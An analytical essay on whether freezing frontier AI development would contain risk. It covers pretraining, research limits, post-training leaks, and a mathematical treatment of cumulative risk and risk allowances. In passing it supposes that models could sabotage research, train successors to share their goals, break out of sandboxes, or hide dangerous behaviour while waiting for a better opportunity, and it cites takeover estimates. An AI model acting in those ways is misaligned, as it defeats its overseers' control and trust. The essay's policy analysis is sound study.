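The strongest reason to think present models could be enough to advance pretraining is Pachocki's view that a flood of such advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. He reasons from mathematics, where OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before a better base model suddenly produced groundbreaking results. He adds that deep learning researchers have often overlooked simple insights for years. The model that produced the mathematical results already exists, so a freeze at the present frontier would leave it available for pretraining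 research.

There are two reasons to doubt that the same thing would happen in AI research. First, mathematicians can often check a proof by reading it, but AI researchers must train a model to find out whether a new training method works. Pachocki says that deep learning relies more on experiments. Second, he attributes most of the steep drop in OpenAI's log-perplexity in 2026 to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. This is consistent with METR's 80% estimate, because log-perplexity measures pretraining at OpenAI, while METR's estimate concerns the test scores of finished models at Anthropic.

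Models can already improve designs by themselves when a computer can score each attempt. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 designed more efficient quantum circuits by proposing a design, getting feedback from an automated evaluator and trying again, with no human input between rounds. Some of its designs were at least ten times better than published ones. Research on training methods could use the same loop whenever a small training run gives a reliable score. If the results also held at larger scales, a company could run thousands of these loops while its best model stayed the same.

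### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues would restrict research because limits on training runs alone would not stop models from improving. Their draft treaty would prohibit narrowly defined research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would enforce the ban partly through interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers.

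Small experiments would be almost impossible to police, since anyone can run a test of 10^15 operations on a single chip. But before a company spent months on a large run, it would have to try a new method in larger experiments to learn whether it still works at that scale. The draft treaty already requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. If the authority refused to approve runs that test more efficient training methods, researchers would find it much harder to learn which of their ideas work.

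Refusing approval would also block useful work, because methods that make training cheaper may also make a model cheaper to run or let a university build a small model for medicine. The authority would have to judge the purpose of each experiment, and it would face the same difficulties as in judging whether a model update is safety work.

AI Futures Project would avoid most of those judgments by leaving companies only about 5% of their compute for making models more capable. In its modelling, the group assumes that the published safety research adds as much to capabilities as another 5% of compute would. Companies could still choose which experiments to run, but they could run far fewer.

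Supporters of a freeze disagree about whether developers should publish their methods. Alaga and Schuett propose a ban on publication, which would make it harder for others to catch up but let each leader profit from its secrets. AI Futures Project has recommended publishing all AI research under an international agreement. Publication would weaken the leaders' incentive to advance but make it cheaper for everyone else to reach the frozen level. Under a freeze with a common ceiling, the better policy depends mainly on how dangerous it would be for more developers to reach that ceiling.

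### Limits on AI's help with research

Amodei wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant as a first version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that he said even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on the next generation immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. He proposes a much stronger limit of 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that safety experts think his proposals would still fail to stop the most dangerous advances.

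The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October 2026. If a company finished a model every six weeks and needed each model's help to start on the next, a 14-day wait before using each model would lengthen the cycle by a third. A wait of 60 to 90 days would make the cycle about 2.4 to 3.1 times as long. The real effect would be smaller, because older models and human researchers would keep working during the wait.

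AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would go further, barring a company that finished a model in July 2026 from using it for AI research until April 2027. The rule slows development most when models improve quickly, because a nine-month-old model is then much weaker than the newest one. AI Futures Project thinks this could win over people who doubt that rapid self-improvement will happen, since they would expect the rule to barely slow development. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. Companies would probably release models to the public before using them in their own research, giving society more warning.

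Under a freeze, however, all these waiting periods would expire. No stronger model would arrive to restart them, so after at most nine months a company could use its best model for research until the freeze ended. Waiting periods therefore suit a slowdown better. A freeze would need a permanent limit on which models may help with AI research. AI Futures Project mentions a fixed capability limit for such models, but thinks one country could keep it constant on its own only if the limit were fairly high.

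Even a complete ban on AI help would not stop algorithmic progress. If Anthropic is improving 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, removing AI would slow it to about 1.2 times the old pace. Human researchers found the improvements that Ho and colleagues measured, so the compute ceiling would still have to fall.

Enforcing any of these rules requires someone to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. AI Futures Project expects auditors inside the companies to manage this after some practice. The group would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. An opinion article in The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, expresses doubt that such limits could work between rival countries. Past arms treaties capped missiles, which satellites could count, and the 1963 treaty on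 nuclear tests left out underground explosions because other countries could not detect them from a distance. A data centre training a new model looks from outside like one answering users' questions. Inspectors inside the building would still have to read a model's work to find out whether it was helping researchers design a cheaper one.

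## How existing models improve without a new base model

A company has to train a new base model to benefit from a cheaper training method, but it can also make its finished product more capable while keeping its existing base model. A freeze permits most ways of doing this. The resulting gains are a leak, meaning a rise in capability that the rules of a freeze do not prevent.

### Five ways to improve a fixed base model

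The largest gains have probably come from reinforcement learning on reasoning. The developer gives the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a mathematics exercise or a broken program with a set of tests. The model writes out many attempts step by step, the computer scores them, and training adjusts the weights so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely. Over many problems, the model learns useful habits, such as checking its work and starting again when an approach fails. OpenAI says GPT-4 could already reason productively in this way, which led the company to train for it directly.

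More inference per question also helps. A model can write out more reasoning before it answers, or make several attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a type of problem half the time would succeed 75% of the time with two attempts and 97% with five, with no change to its weights. This assumes that someone can easily pick out the right answer. A compiler or proof checker can do that for code and mathematics, but few such checks exist for legal advice or business strategy.

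Programmers can also improve the software around the model, often called scaffolding or a harness. It runs the model's commands, stores its notes and shows it the resulting errors. Good scaffolding helps most with long tasks, because small error rates compound. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time finishes the whole task only 36% of the time. If the software tests every step and allows one retry, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole task 95%. In early tests, giving agents instructions written by people on how to do a job also raised their pass rates by roughly 16 percentage points.

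Another method is to divide work among many copies of a model running at once. The gain depends on how much of the work can happen in parallel. If a fifth of a project has to be done in sequence, ten copies finish it about 3.6 times as fast as one, and adding more copies can never make it more than five times as fast. Early attempts at running large teams of agents were often chaotic, and it is unclear whether better software would fix that or whether the models have to improve.

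Finally, a developer can fine-tune the model on better data, including solutions written by experts and the model's own best work. If a model needs 100 attempts to solve a problem, the developer can train it on the successful attempt until it needs only a few. This turns one-time spending on inference into a lasting improvement in the weights, and the developer can then repeat the process with harder problems.

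### Gains expressed as training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a 2023 paper by Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain and two co-authors, proposed a common unit for such gains. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 operations scores 60% on a test, and a search tool raises its score to 70%. If a model without the tool would need 10^25 operations to score 70%, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is 10.

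Davidson and his co-authors used published results, without running new experiments, to estimate how much extra training compute would improve a model as much as each post-training enhancement did. Most of the enhancements they surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so on a benchmark where an enhancement was equivalent to a fivefold increase, the enhanced model would have performed like one trained with about 10^26 operations.

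These numbers describe the methods of 2023, before reasoning models, and each applies only to the benchmark used to measure it. They also can't simply be multiplied together. If a search tool and a better prompt each give a fivefold gain but correct the same mistakes, using both may give only about a fivefold gain.

Later measurements mostly compare finished models. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the best reasoning models rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 15 points a year. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. Post-training probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because developers had less reason to put their best work into non-reasoning models once reasoning models were ahead.

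### What a freeze in March 2023 would have stopped

The open letter of March 2023 called for a halt at GPT-4's level. OpenAI's published scores give a rough idea of what would have happened if governments had imposed that halt and kept it in place, but applied it only to pretraining.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity scores of 13 base models, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the earlier rate, it would have fallen by about 0.06 in the 33 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, raising the typical probability given to the correct token only from about 40% to 43%. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress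 from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

Over the same period, OpenAI's models became able to do much longer tasks. The task lengths in the table are METR's estimates of the models' time horizons, as listed in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Release | Task length | Time to double since the model above |
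|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours | 4 months |

Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, log-perplexity fell by 0.08 and task length grew eightfold, from 30 seconds to 4 minutes. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, log-perplexity fell less, but task length grew about 90-fold. METR's estimates for recent models are very uncertain. Its range for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two months after GPT-5.2, is 5 to 66 hours. But even if GPT-5.2's true figure were only two hours, task length would have grown 30-fold since GPT-4.

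Epoch AI also found large gains on other benchmarks from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and again from GPT-4 to GPT-5, though it used different benchmarks for the two steps because no single test covers the whole period.

OpenAI trained new base models between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, such as GPT-4o, so the improvement didn't come from post-training alone. Outside analysts disagree about which later models share a base. A ceiling set at GPT-4's log-perplexity plus a small margin would have allowed most of these new base models. If the freeze had banned all new base models, OpenAI would have had to do its reinforcement learning on GPT-4 rather than on newer designs that might be cheaper to run. Reinforcement learning requires the model to attempt problems many times, so a more expensive base model would have slowed progress.

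GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025, is the main exception to the flat record. According to thezvi, its score is similar to that of GPT-5.5, which came out in 2026. A pretraining freeze would have blocked GPT-4.5 but not necessarily o1 or GPT-5, which set new highs on Epoch AI's index.

### Whether the flat line is real

If Ord is right that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, the cause could be an uncorrected change of tokenizer after GPT-4. Suppose the new tokens hold 5% more text on average, so each one is harder to predict. A newer model that scored 0.91 per token would then match a score of 0.87 under the old tokenizer. The chart would show no progress since GPT-4, although the model had improved half as much as OpenAI's models did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

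The choice of test text could also distort the curve. OpenAI warns that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what it trained them on. For the same reason, a later model trained on more code could score better on this test without being better at anything else. The steep drop in 2026 might partly reflect more code in the training data. Recent models may also have helped write some of the code in the test set, which would make that code easier for similar models to predict.

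Errors of this size would change the estimate of how much pretraining contributed, but they probably wouldn't explain a 90-fold rise in task length. Generalising from one company is riskier. OpenAI's rivals may have steadily improved their base models while OpenAI did not, in which case a pretraining freeze would have slowed them more.

If the chart is roughly right, a pretraining freeze imposed in March 2023 would have barely slowed OpenAI for almost three years. It would have begun to matter in early 2026, when five months at the new rate lowered log-perplexity as much as the previous three years had. The models that followed were the ones that worried people most. OpenAI says that "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged once its base models scored below 0.8. So a freeze that looked useless at the end of 2025 could have prevented a dangerous jump in capabilities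 a few months later.

### Inference and the rules on training

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord argues that when developers put more computing power into inference and less into pretraining, the effect on regulation depends on whether they use the extra inference to serve customers or to train the next model.

If developers serve customers with models that use more computation on each question, somebody has to pay for that computation every time. The first systems that match human workers might then be so expensive to run that they have less immediate effect on the economy. Stolen or openly published weights would also be less useful to anyone without a large supply of chips. But thresholds based on training compute would stop working, because a model below the threshold could perform like one above it if the user spent enough on each question.

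If developers use the inference during training, they pay for it once and every user benefits. Ord describes a cycle called iterated distillation and amplification, in which the developer lets the model think for a long time, trains it to reach the same answers quickly, and then repeats the process with the improved model. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go by a similar method. Ord thinks the effects could range from reviving the growth of pretraining to a form of recursive self-improvement.

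Extra inference undermines a freeze more when developers use it to train a model than when users pay for it on each attempt. Suppose an attempt at a dangerous task normally takes $100 of inference, and using a hundred times as much makes success likely. Few people would spend $10,000 on an attempt, although a government or a criminal group might. If a developer later trains the model to do the same task with ordinary amounts of inference, the cost falls to $100 for everyone with access to the new version, unless the developer's safeguards stop them.

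*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) examines how improvement without a new base model affects laws written around pretraining. Caputo uses "pretraining frontier" for the most capability that developers can reach by scaling up pretraining alone. In early 2025, he saw signs that a shortage of text would soon hold them there, since leading models already used around 15 trillion of the world's estimated 300 trillion tokens. OpenAI's gains in 2026 suggest that the limit was less firm than it looked, but a freeze would create a similar limit by law, and his warnings about it would apply.

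Caputo warns that if progress comes from sources other than pretraining, scaling laws no longer give regulators much advance notice of how well a new model will perform. He also expects many more companies to produce frontier models, so a regulator could no longer keep track by watching a few big ones. The wording of the EU's AI Act is another problem. The Act covers "models", while more of the risk may come from whole systems and agents. It also counts the "cumulative compute" used in training, a phrase that Caputo thinks would have to be stretched quite far to include reasoning.

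Some campaigners prefer a moratorium on new data centres because large buildings are easy to see. A moratorium would make chips scarcer, which would slow pretraining, reinforcement learning and heavy inference, but it would hardly affect a programmer who writes better scaffolding for an existing model.

| Method | Changes the weights | Who can do it | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | Yes | Developers, and others with the weights and enough chips | A cap on post-training compute |
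| More inference per question | No | Any paying user | Prices and the supply of chips |
| Scaffolding and written instructions | No | Any programmer | Very little |
| Many copies working together | No | Any paying user | Limits on accounts and chips |
| Fine-tuning on better data | Yes | Developers, and others with the weights | Inspection of training data |

Testing new scaffolding uses some inference, so a chip shortage would slow this work a little. The total gain may also be modest. Even people who point out this gap in moratoriums think that better software and instructions might make a fixed model only two or three times as effective, and that the easiest improvements may come first.

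### Whether the base model sets a limit

Pachocki's description of AI development suggests that all these gains must eventually level off. In the post with the perplexity scores, he distinguishes pretraining, which creates an AI and in which new abilities emerge unpredictably, from later "targeted elicitation", which draws out abilities the model already has. On this view, if pretraining were frozen, progress could continue only until developers had used up the hidden abilities of existing models.

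The formula for repeated attempts gives this argument some support. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts give it only about a 0.1% chance of success. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, because a developer cannot reward successful attempts if there aren't any. But developers can often break a hard problem into steps that the model sometimes gets right, or train it on easier problems until it begins to solve harder ones. So further training may allow the same base model to solve problems it cannot solve today.

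Towards the end of 2025, after almost three years of nearly flat pretraining, the doubling time for task length shortened from about six months to about four. It should have lengthened if the limit were close. Results on individual tests were more mixed. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports OpenAI's own comparison of GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1, released four weeks earlier. The score tripled from 17.6% to 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, but rose only from 50.8% to 55.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic programming tasks. GPT-5.2 may have had a new or refreshed base model, so post-training might not account for all of the gains.

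METR's tasks are also a favourable test for post-training. Lee points out that, like most benchmarks, they are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. Reinforcement learning works best on this kind of task. In many real jobs, the goals change along the way and people disagree about whether the result is any good. Post-training gains in these jobs may have been much smaller, and could level off sooner.

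The best evidence that the base model matters comes from mathematics. OpenAI's breakthrough on open problems came only after the company moved to a better base model, although it had spent years improving reasoning in its earlier models. Other improvements made at the same time may also have contributed. To test this, OpenAI would have to apply its latest post-training to an older base model and give it the same problems.

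Both sets of results make sense if post-training mainly helps a model work longer and more reliably at things it can partly do, while a better base model can do things the old one could not do at all. If so, how well a pretraining freeze works depends on the danger. A long cyberattack consists largely of steps that current models can sometimes do, so greater reliability could be enough for it to succeed. Designing a new kind of weapon might require a scientific insight that no amount of post-training would produce.

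### What a rule on fine-tuning could limit

A freeze meant to cover finished models as well as base models needs a rule on post-training. The rule could limit total post-training compute, the measured gain over the frozen model, or the purposes for which developers may train.

A compute limit is the easiest kind of limit to write. For example, Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would cap post-training of older models at 10^23 operations, which is 0.5% of GPT-4's training compute and 0.02% of Grok 4's. The cap would stop large-scale reinforcement learning, but many of the enhancements that Davidson and his co-authors surveyed could fit under it, because fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

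The limit would also have to count the computation used for the model's attempts at practice problems, not just for updates to its weights. If a company spent 9 × 10^23 operations on attempts and 10^23 on updates, counting only the updates would capture a tenth of the total. The limit would also have to include the computation another model uses to write training examples. The regulator should add up all post-training done since the freeze began on a base model and its descendants, or companies could split a large run into small ones.

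Existing law uses a much looser limit to decide who counts as a model's provider. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 generally treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Grok 4, a third is about 1.7 × 10^26 operations, more than eight times what GPT-4 took to train. That threshold may be a reasonable way to decide who must supply the required documentation, but it would hardly restrain anyone during a freeze.

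A limit on measured gain comes closer to what people care about. Its main difficulty is that a model's score depends on how much inference the tester allows. Suppose the frozen model solves 40% of a set of problems with one attempt at each, and 64% with two. An updated version that solves 60% with one attempt is much better, but a company could make it look worse by giving it one attempt and the frozen model two. The regulator would have to fix the amount of inference in advance, preferably at several levels, since an update might help only when the model has a long time to think.

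Scaffolding, the software built around a model, creates a similar choice. If the regulator tests the frozen and updated models with today's best scaffolding, the difference between their scores measures what fine-tuning has added. But if better scaffolding has raised both scores by 15 points since the freeze began, that difference doesn't include the rise. To measure it, the regulator would also have to compare the updated model's score with the frozen model's score on the first day of the freeze. This second comparison is more important if society imposed the freeze because it had exhausted its risk allowance, since an attacker benefits from better scaffolding as much as from better weights. The regulator might then have to order a developer to restrict a model whose weights had not changed.

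A company can describe almost any update as safety work, so a limit on the purpose of updates would have to depend on the training material instead of the company's stated aims. An inspector can check whether a list of practice tasks includes breaking into computer networks, growing viruses or designing better training methods. This would work best where a dangerous skill depends on specialised knowledge, and badly against general improvements in reasoning, because a model that practises mathematics and ordinary programming may also become better at attacking software.

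None of these rules would bind people who already have a model's weights. Davidson and his co-authors warned that enhancements to frontier models are hard to govern because many actors could make them. For models whose weights only the developer has, a regulator could combine the rules to save effort. Small updates on ordinary subjects could go ahead after a simple declaration, while any update that used more than, say, 10^22 operations or included tasks on the restricted list would need testing before release.

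## Whether a freeze stops risk from adding up

Even if regulators enforced all of these rules perfectly and no model, old or new, became more capable after the first day of a freeze, cumulative risk would keep rising because people would go on using the frozen models. Each year, a criminal could misuse one or an agent could break out of its sandbox.

### Ten years after the allowance runs out

When the risk rate changes over time, the chance of a catastrophe over the whole period is

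1 − e^(−H)

where H is the sum of the yearly rates. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives an example with monthly rates. A rate of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which makes the probability about 11%. At low rates, the result is almost the same as the one from multiplying the yearly chances of survival. The formula also works at very high rates. A rate of 100% a year doesn't make a catastrophe certain within the year, because a rate describes how fast risk is accumulating at a given moment, much as a car's speed describes how fast it is covering distance. If the rate stayed at 100% for a whole year, the chance of a catastrophe in that year would be 63%.

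In an invented example, a body set a risk allowance of 1%, developers have used it up, and the risk rate is now 0.2% a year. The table shows how much risk the next ten years would add.

| What happens to the rate | Rate in the tenth year | Sum of the ten rates | Chance of catastrophe in the ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, rate falls 30% a year | 0.008% | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| Freeze, rate stays the same | 0.2% | 2% | 2% |
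| Freeze, rate grows 30% a year through leaks | 2.1% | 8.5% | 8% |
| No freeze, rate doubles every year | 102% | 205% | 87% |

All three freezes are far safer than no freeze, but under each of them cumulative risk still exceeds the 1% that society set out to accept. In the most favourable case it reaches about 1.6%.

Leaks, such as cheaper training and better post-training, matter more the longer the freeze lasts. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* describes a similar pattern in human mortality, which combines a constant risk of death with one that grows exponentially with age. In the leaking freeze, the first three years add only 0.8% risk, compared with 0.6% at a constant rate, but the last three years account for almost 60% of the ten-year risk. A long freeze with leaks of this size mostly postpones the danger, since the chance of a catastrophe reaches 72% after twenty years, a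 level that unrestricted development would reach in a little over nine.

### How fast the rate has to fall

If the rate starts at r and falls by a fraction d every year, all future years together add up to

r / d

If the yearly risk starts at 0.2% and falls by 10% a year, the total stays below 2% however long the freeze lasts. The limit is 1% if the risk falls by 20% a year, and 0.4% if it halves every year. Ord's series of shrinking risks per century stays below 10% for the same reason.

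An open-ended freeze can stay within a finite allowance only if the yearly rates add up to a finite total, and a falling rate doesn't guarantee that. If the rate fell from 0.2% to 0.02% a year and stayed there, the freeze would use up another 1% every fifty years. Even a rate that approaches zero can fall too slowly to keep the total finite. If it were 0.2% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the total would pass 1% in the 83rd year and keep growing without limit.

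Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use this condition to argue against stopping technological progress. Like Ord, they reason that any constant risk eventually makes a catastrophe certain, including in a world whose technology has permanently stopped advancing. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might then be lower than it is today, but people would have to go through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards again, and with enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe. If more advanced technology eventually makes the world safer, faster progress shortens the dangerous period.

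Their argument compares probabilities over all time, so it is of little use for judging an allowance with a deadline. At a constant risk of 0.2% a year, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 82% over a century and 14% over a thousand years. If a catastrophe were eventually certain with or without a freeze, the two futures would be equally bad by their measure, even though in the example the risk over the first ten years is 2% with a constant-rate freeze and 87% without one.

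Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a case in which slower progress is safer. In it, the rate depends on technology and on protective policies and tools that improve with time, whatever the pace of technology. Protection divides the rate by the square of the time elapsed. If technological danger grows with the square root of time, the total is finite, at about twice the initial yearly rate. If it grows with the power 1.5, the total is infinite and survival becomes impossible. A freeze therefore helps most if defences improve while AI stands still. *What is existential security* quotes Ord's reason to think that the rate could keep falling without ever greater effort, which is that some work, such as building better institutions or understanding the risks, lowers the danger in many later periods at once.

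### State risk and step risk

The yearly risk might also drop as soon as a freeze begins. In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter asked what would happen if growth halted for 1,000 years. As the commenter understood the model under discussion, the yearly risk would stay constant, so the total would keep growing. The commenter instead expected the yearly risk to fall almost to zero, because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies.

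Whether a freeze stops risk from adding up depends on the kind of risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in his book *Superintelligence*, and EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains the difference. A state risk comes from being in a particular situation, so it grows with the time spent there. For example, the risk of an asteroid strike grows the longer people go without a way to deflect asteroids. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. The entry names AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

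If all AI risk were step risk, a freeze without leaks would keep the total at the allowance's limit for as long as the freeze lasted. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that complete stagnation is safest when the danger comes only from developing new technology. But a temporary freeze would not by itself lower the eventual total, because the same steps taken afterwards with no better precautions would carry the same risk.

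According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, Bostrom considers the state risks of the world before advanced AI low compared with the step risk of creating it. But a freeze now would begin after developers have already taken many steps, and people use the resulting models every day. A step such as inventing a dangerous technology can create a lasting state risk. Nuclear weapons, for example, have been a danger ever since their invention, though a greater one in some decades than in others.

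Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assigns both kinds of risk to AI. A model in use carries state risk every month, because people have repeated chances to misuse it and it has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model carries step risk in proportion to the capability gained, however fast the developer gains it. If both are constant, the sum H over a period is

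H = (state risk per year × years) + (step risk per unit of capability × units gained)

A freeze without leaks reduces the second term to zero, and a leak brings part of it back. If the risk was 0.4% a year before the freeze, half from each source, the freeze would immediately cut it to 0.2%, the rate in the example above, but no further. A smaller developer that caught up to a common ceiling would add no step risk on this accounting, because the frontier would not have moved, but it would add state risk, because one more company would be running a model that capable.

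State risk depends heavily on where the ceiling is. Gan illustrates this with a scenario based on AI Futures Project's worked example, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything within 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan assumes that state risk and step risk contribute equally throughout. At the start, state risk accumulates at a rate of about 0.24% a month, so a year's pause with no progress in safety would add 2.8%. At the end, the rate is about 60% a month, so a one-month pause would carry a 45% chance of catastrophe.

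These figures depend on the 75% risk, which is high. Gan notes that one group of forecasters put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. If full-speed development carried a 10% risk and everything else in the scenario stayed the same, a year's pause at the start would add about 0.2%.

A pause adds state risk, but it can lower the total risk if researchers use the time to make later models safer. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start cuts the total risk from 75% to 40%. But Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match AI Futures Project's judgment that careful regulation could achieve 40%, so the result doesn't independently confirm that judgment. If the research achieved nothing, the pause would only add risk. A pause after about the sixteenth month would also raise the total risk, because the existing model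 would already be very dangerous and little development would remain for the research to make safer.

The same safety research could keep the total risk bounded even if the freeze never ended. At the productivity Gan assumes, each month of research removes 8.3% of all later risk. A permanent freeze at the start of the scenario would then add about 2.7% risk in total, roughly as much as one year without safety progress. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, and Gan treats that productivity as the central unknown.

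### Why a freeze breaks the limit

A body that sets a 1% limit on risk has committed to accepting no more once it reaches that limit. If it responds with a freeze, it still accepts another 0.2% a year, and after five years the total is 2%, twice its limit. Critics can fairly say that such a freeze violates the limit it is meant to enforce.

A full stop has the same problem, because existing models remain in service. Withdrawing those models would only reduce the problem, since downloaded or stolen copies would survive. So once the allowance runs out, no available response is likely to keep total risk strictly within the limit.

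Supporters of a freeze could answer that adding 2% to the risk is much better than adding 87%. That is a strong reason to freeze, but it sets no upper limit on risk, and neither does the argument for staying ahead of a rival. To keep the limit and still allow a freeze, a body has to change when the freeze begins, how it counts the risk, or what the limit is for.

### Keeping part of the allowance in reserve

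A pilot turns back while the plane still has enough fuel for the return flight. In the same way, a body could start the freeze while enough of the allowance remains to cover the risk of the freeze itself. The latest starting point is

risk already taken = limit − risk expected during the freeze

If the risk under the freeze is a constant 0.2% a year, a three-year freeze adds 0.6%, so with a 1% allowance the freeze must begin when developers have used 0.4%. The table applies the rule to other cases.

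| Freeze | Reserve needed | Risk already taken at the latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Three years, rate falls 30% a year | 0.44% | 0.56% |
| Three years, constant rate | 0.60% | 0.40% |
| Three years, rate grows 30% a year | 0.80% | 0.20% |
| No end date, rate falls 30% a year | 0.67% | 0.33% |
| No end date, constant rate | Unlimited | No start is early enough |

The three-year reserves leave nothing for the fourth year, so they are enough only if the allowance period ends with the freeze or the risk has almost disappeared by then. Otherwise the body has to reserve enough for the rest of the period, including the risk from whatever developers do after the freeze.

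A freeze can have to start very early to keep total risk within an allowance. In the earlier example, a ten-year allowance of 1% ran out after four years because the annual risk rose by 0.1 percentage points each year. If a freeze held the annual risk at its latest level, starting it after the fourth year would bring the ten-year total to about 3.3%, and starting it after the second year would bring the total to 1.9%. To stay within 1%, the freeze would have to start after the first year, when developers had used only a tenth of the allowance.

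Freezing early leaves more of the allowance, and each year of the freeze uses less of it because the models that stay in use are less dangerous. But people would have to give up better models while most of the allowance was unused and probably before anything had gone badly wrong. A government that found this hard to defend might use the reserve and promise to freeze later.

The reserve also depends on a forecast. If analysts expected a rate of 0.2% a year but the true rate was 0.4%, a three-year freeze would add 1.2% of risk, more than the whole allowance. The body could hold back more to allow for such errors, but it would then have to freeze even earlier. If it were uncertain enough, it would have to freeze on the first day. Still, a reserve is the only one of the three replies that keeps the original limit and counts all the risk.

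### Charging each model once

Alternatively, a body could count a model's risk against the allowance when its developer trains it, and count nothing for later use. Once the allowance ran out, nobody could train a more capable model, so no more risk would be counted. People could keep using existing models indefinitely without formally exceeding the limit.

This works if nearly all the risk is step risk. If much of it is state risk, the accounts will understate the total. Suppose developers trained five models and the body counted 0.2% against the allowance for each, using up the full 1%. If every model also carried a state risk of 0.04% for each year in service, the five together would add 0.2% a year. After a ten-year freeze, the true total would be close to 3%, while the accounts still showed 1%.

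The body could include the state risk by deducting the risk of a model's whole working life from the allowance in advance. For a model that carried a risk of 0.2% a year and stayed in service for three years, the deduction would be 0.6%, plus the step risk of training it. This amounts to a reserve. The developer would have to retire the model on the agreed date or have the risk of each extra year deducted too, and no allowance could cover a model with a constant yearly risk and no retirement date.

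Counting the risk once makes more sense when the uncertainty is about the model itself. Suppose analysts think there is a 1% chance that a new model is secretly dangerous, and that a dangerous model would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The risk would be 0.5% in the first year, about 0.25% in the second and 0.125% in the third, and the total could never exceed 1%. Each year without a catastrophe makes it more likely that the model is harmless, so the body could reasonably deduct 1% from the allowance at the start and nothing afterwards. This reasoning fails if a dangerous model might wait for a better opportunity. It also fails for misuse, because new people with new plans get access every year, and a year without an attack is little evidence of what the next group will do.

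Charging once also assumes that people can trace a catastrophe to a particular model. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that this may not be possible. Most discussion concerns decisive risk, in which a sudden event, usually caused by a superintelligence, wipes out humanity or permanently cripples it. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

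Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040 after years of AI-made propaganda, mass unemployment, constant surveillance and insecure household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. People no longer trust the information they receive, governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society not already weakened in these ways might have recovered from the same attack.

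Nobody could have counted this collapse against the allowance on the day a particular model finished training, because the risk depends on how fragile society is when the shock comes. That risk can grow while every model stays the same. Suppose a serious shock has a 10% chance of happening in any year, and society has a 2% chance of failing to recover from it. The risk rate is then 0.2% a year, as in the earlier example. If continued use of the frozen models raised the chance of failure by one percentage point every year, the cumulative risk over a ten-year freeze without leaks would be about 6% instead of 2%. If society became more resilient, the total would be below 2%.

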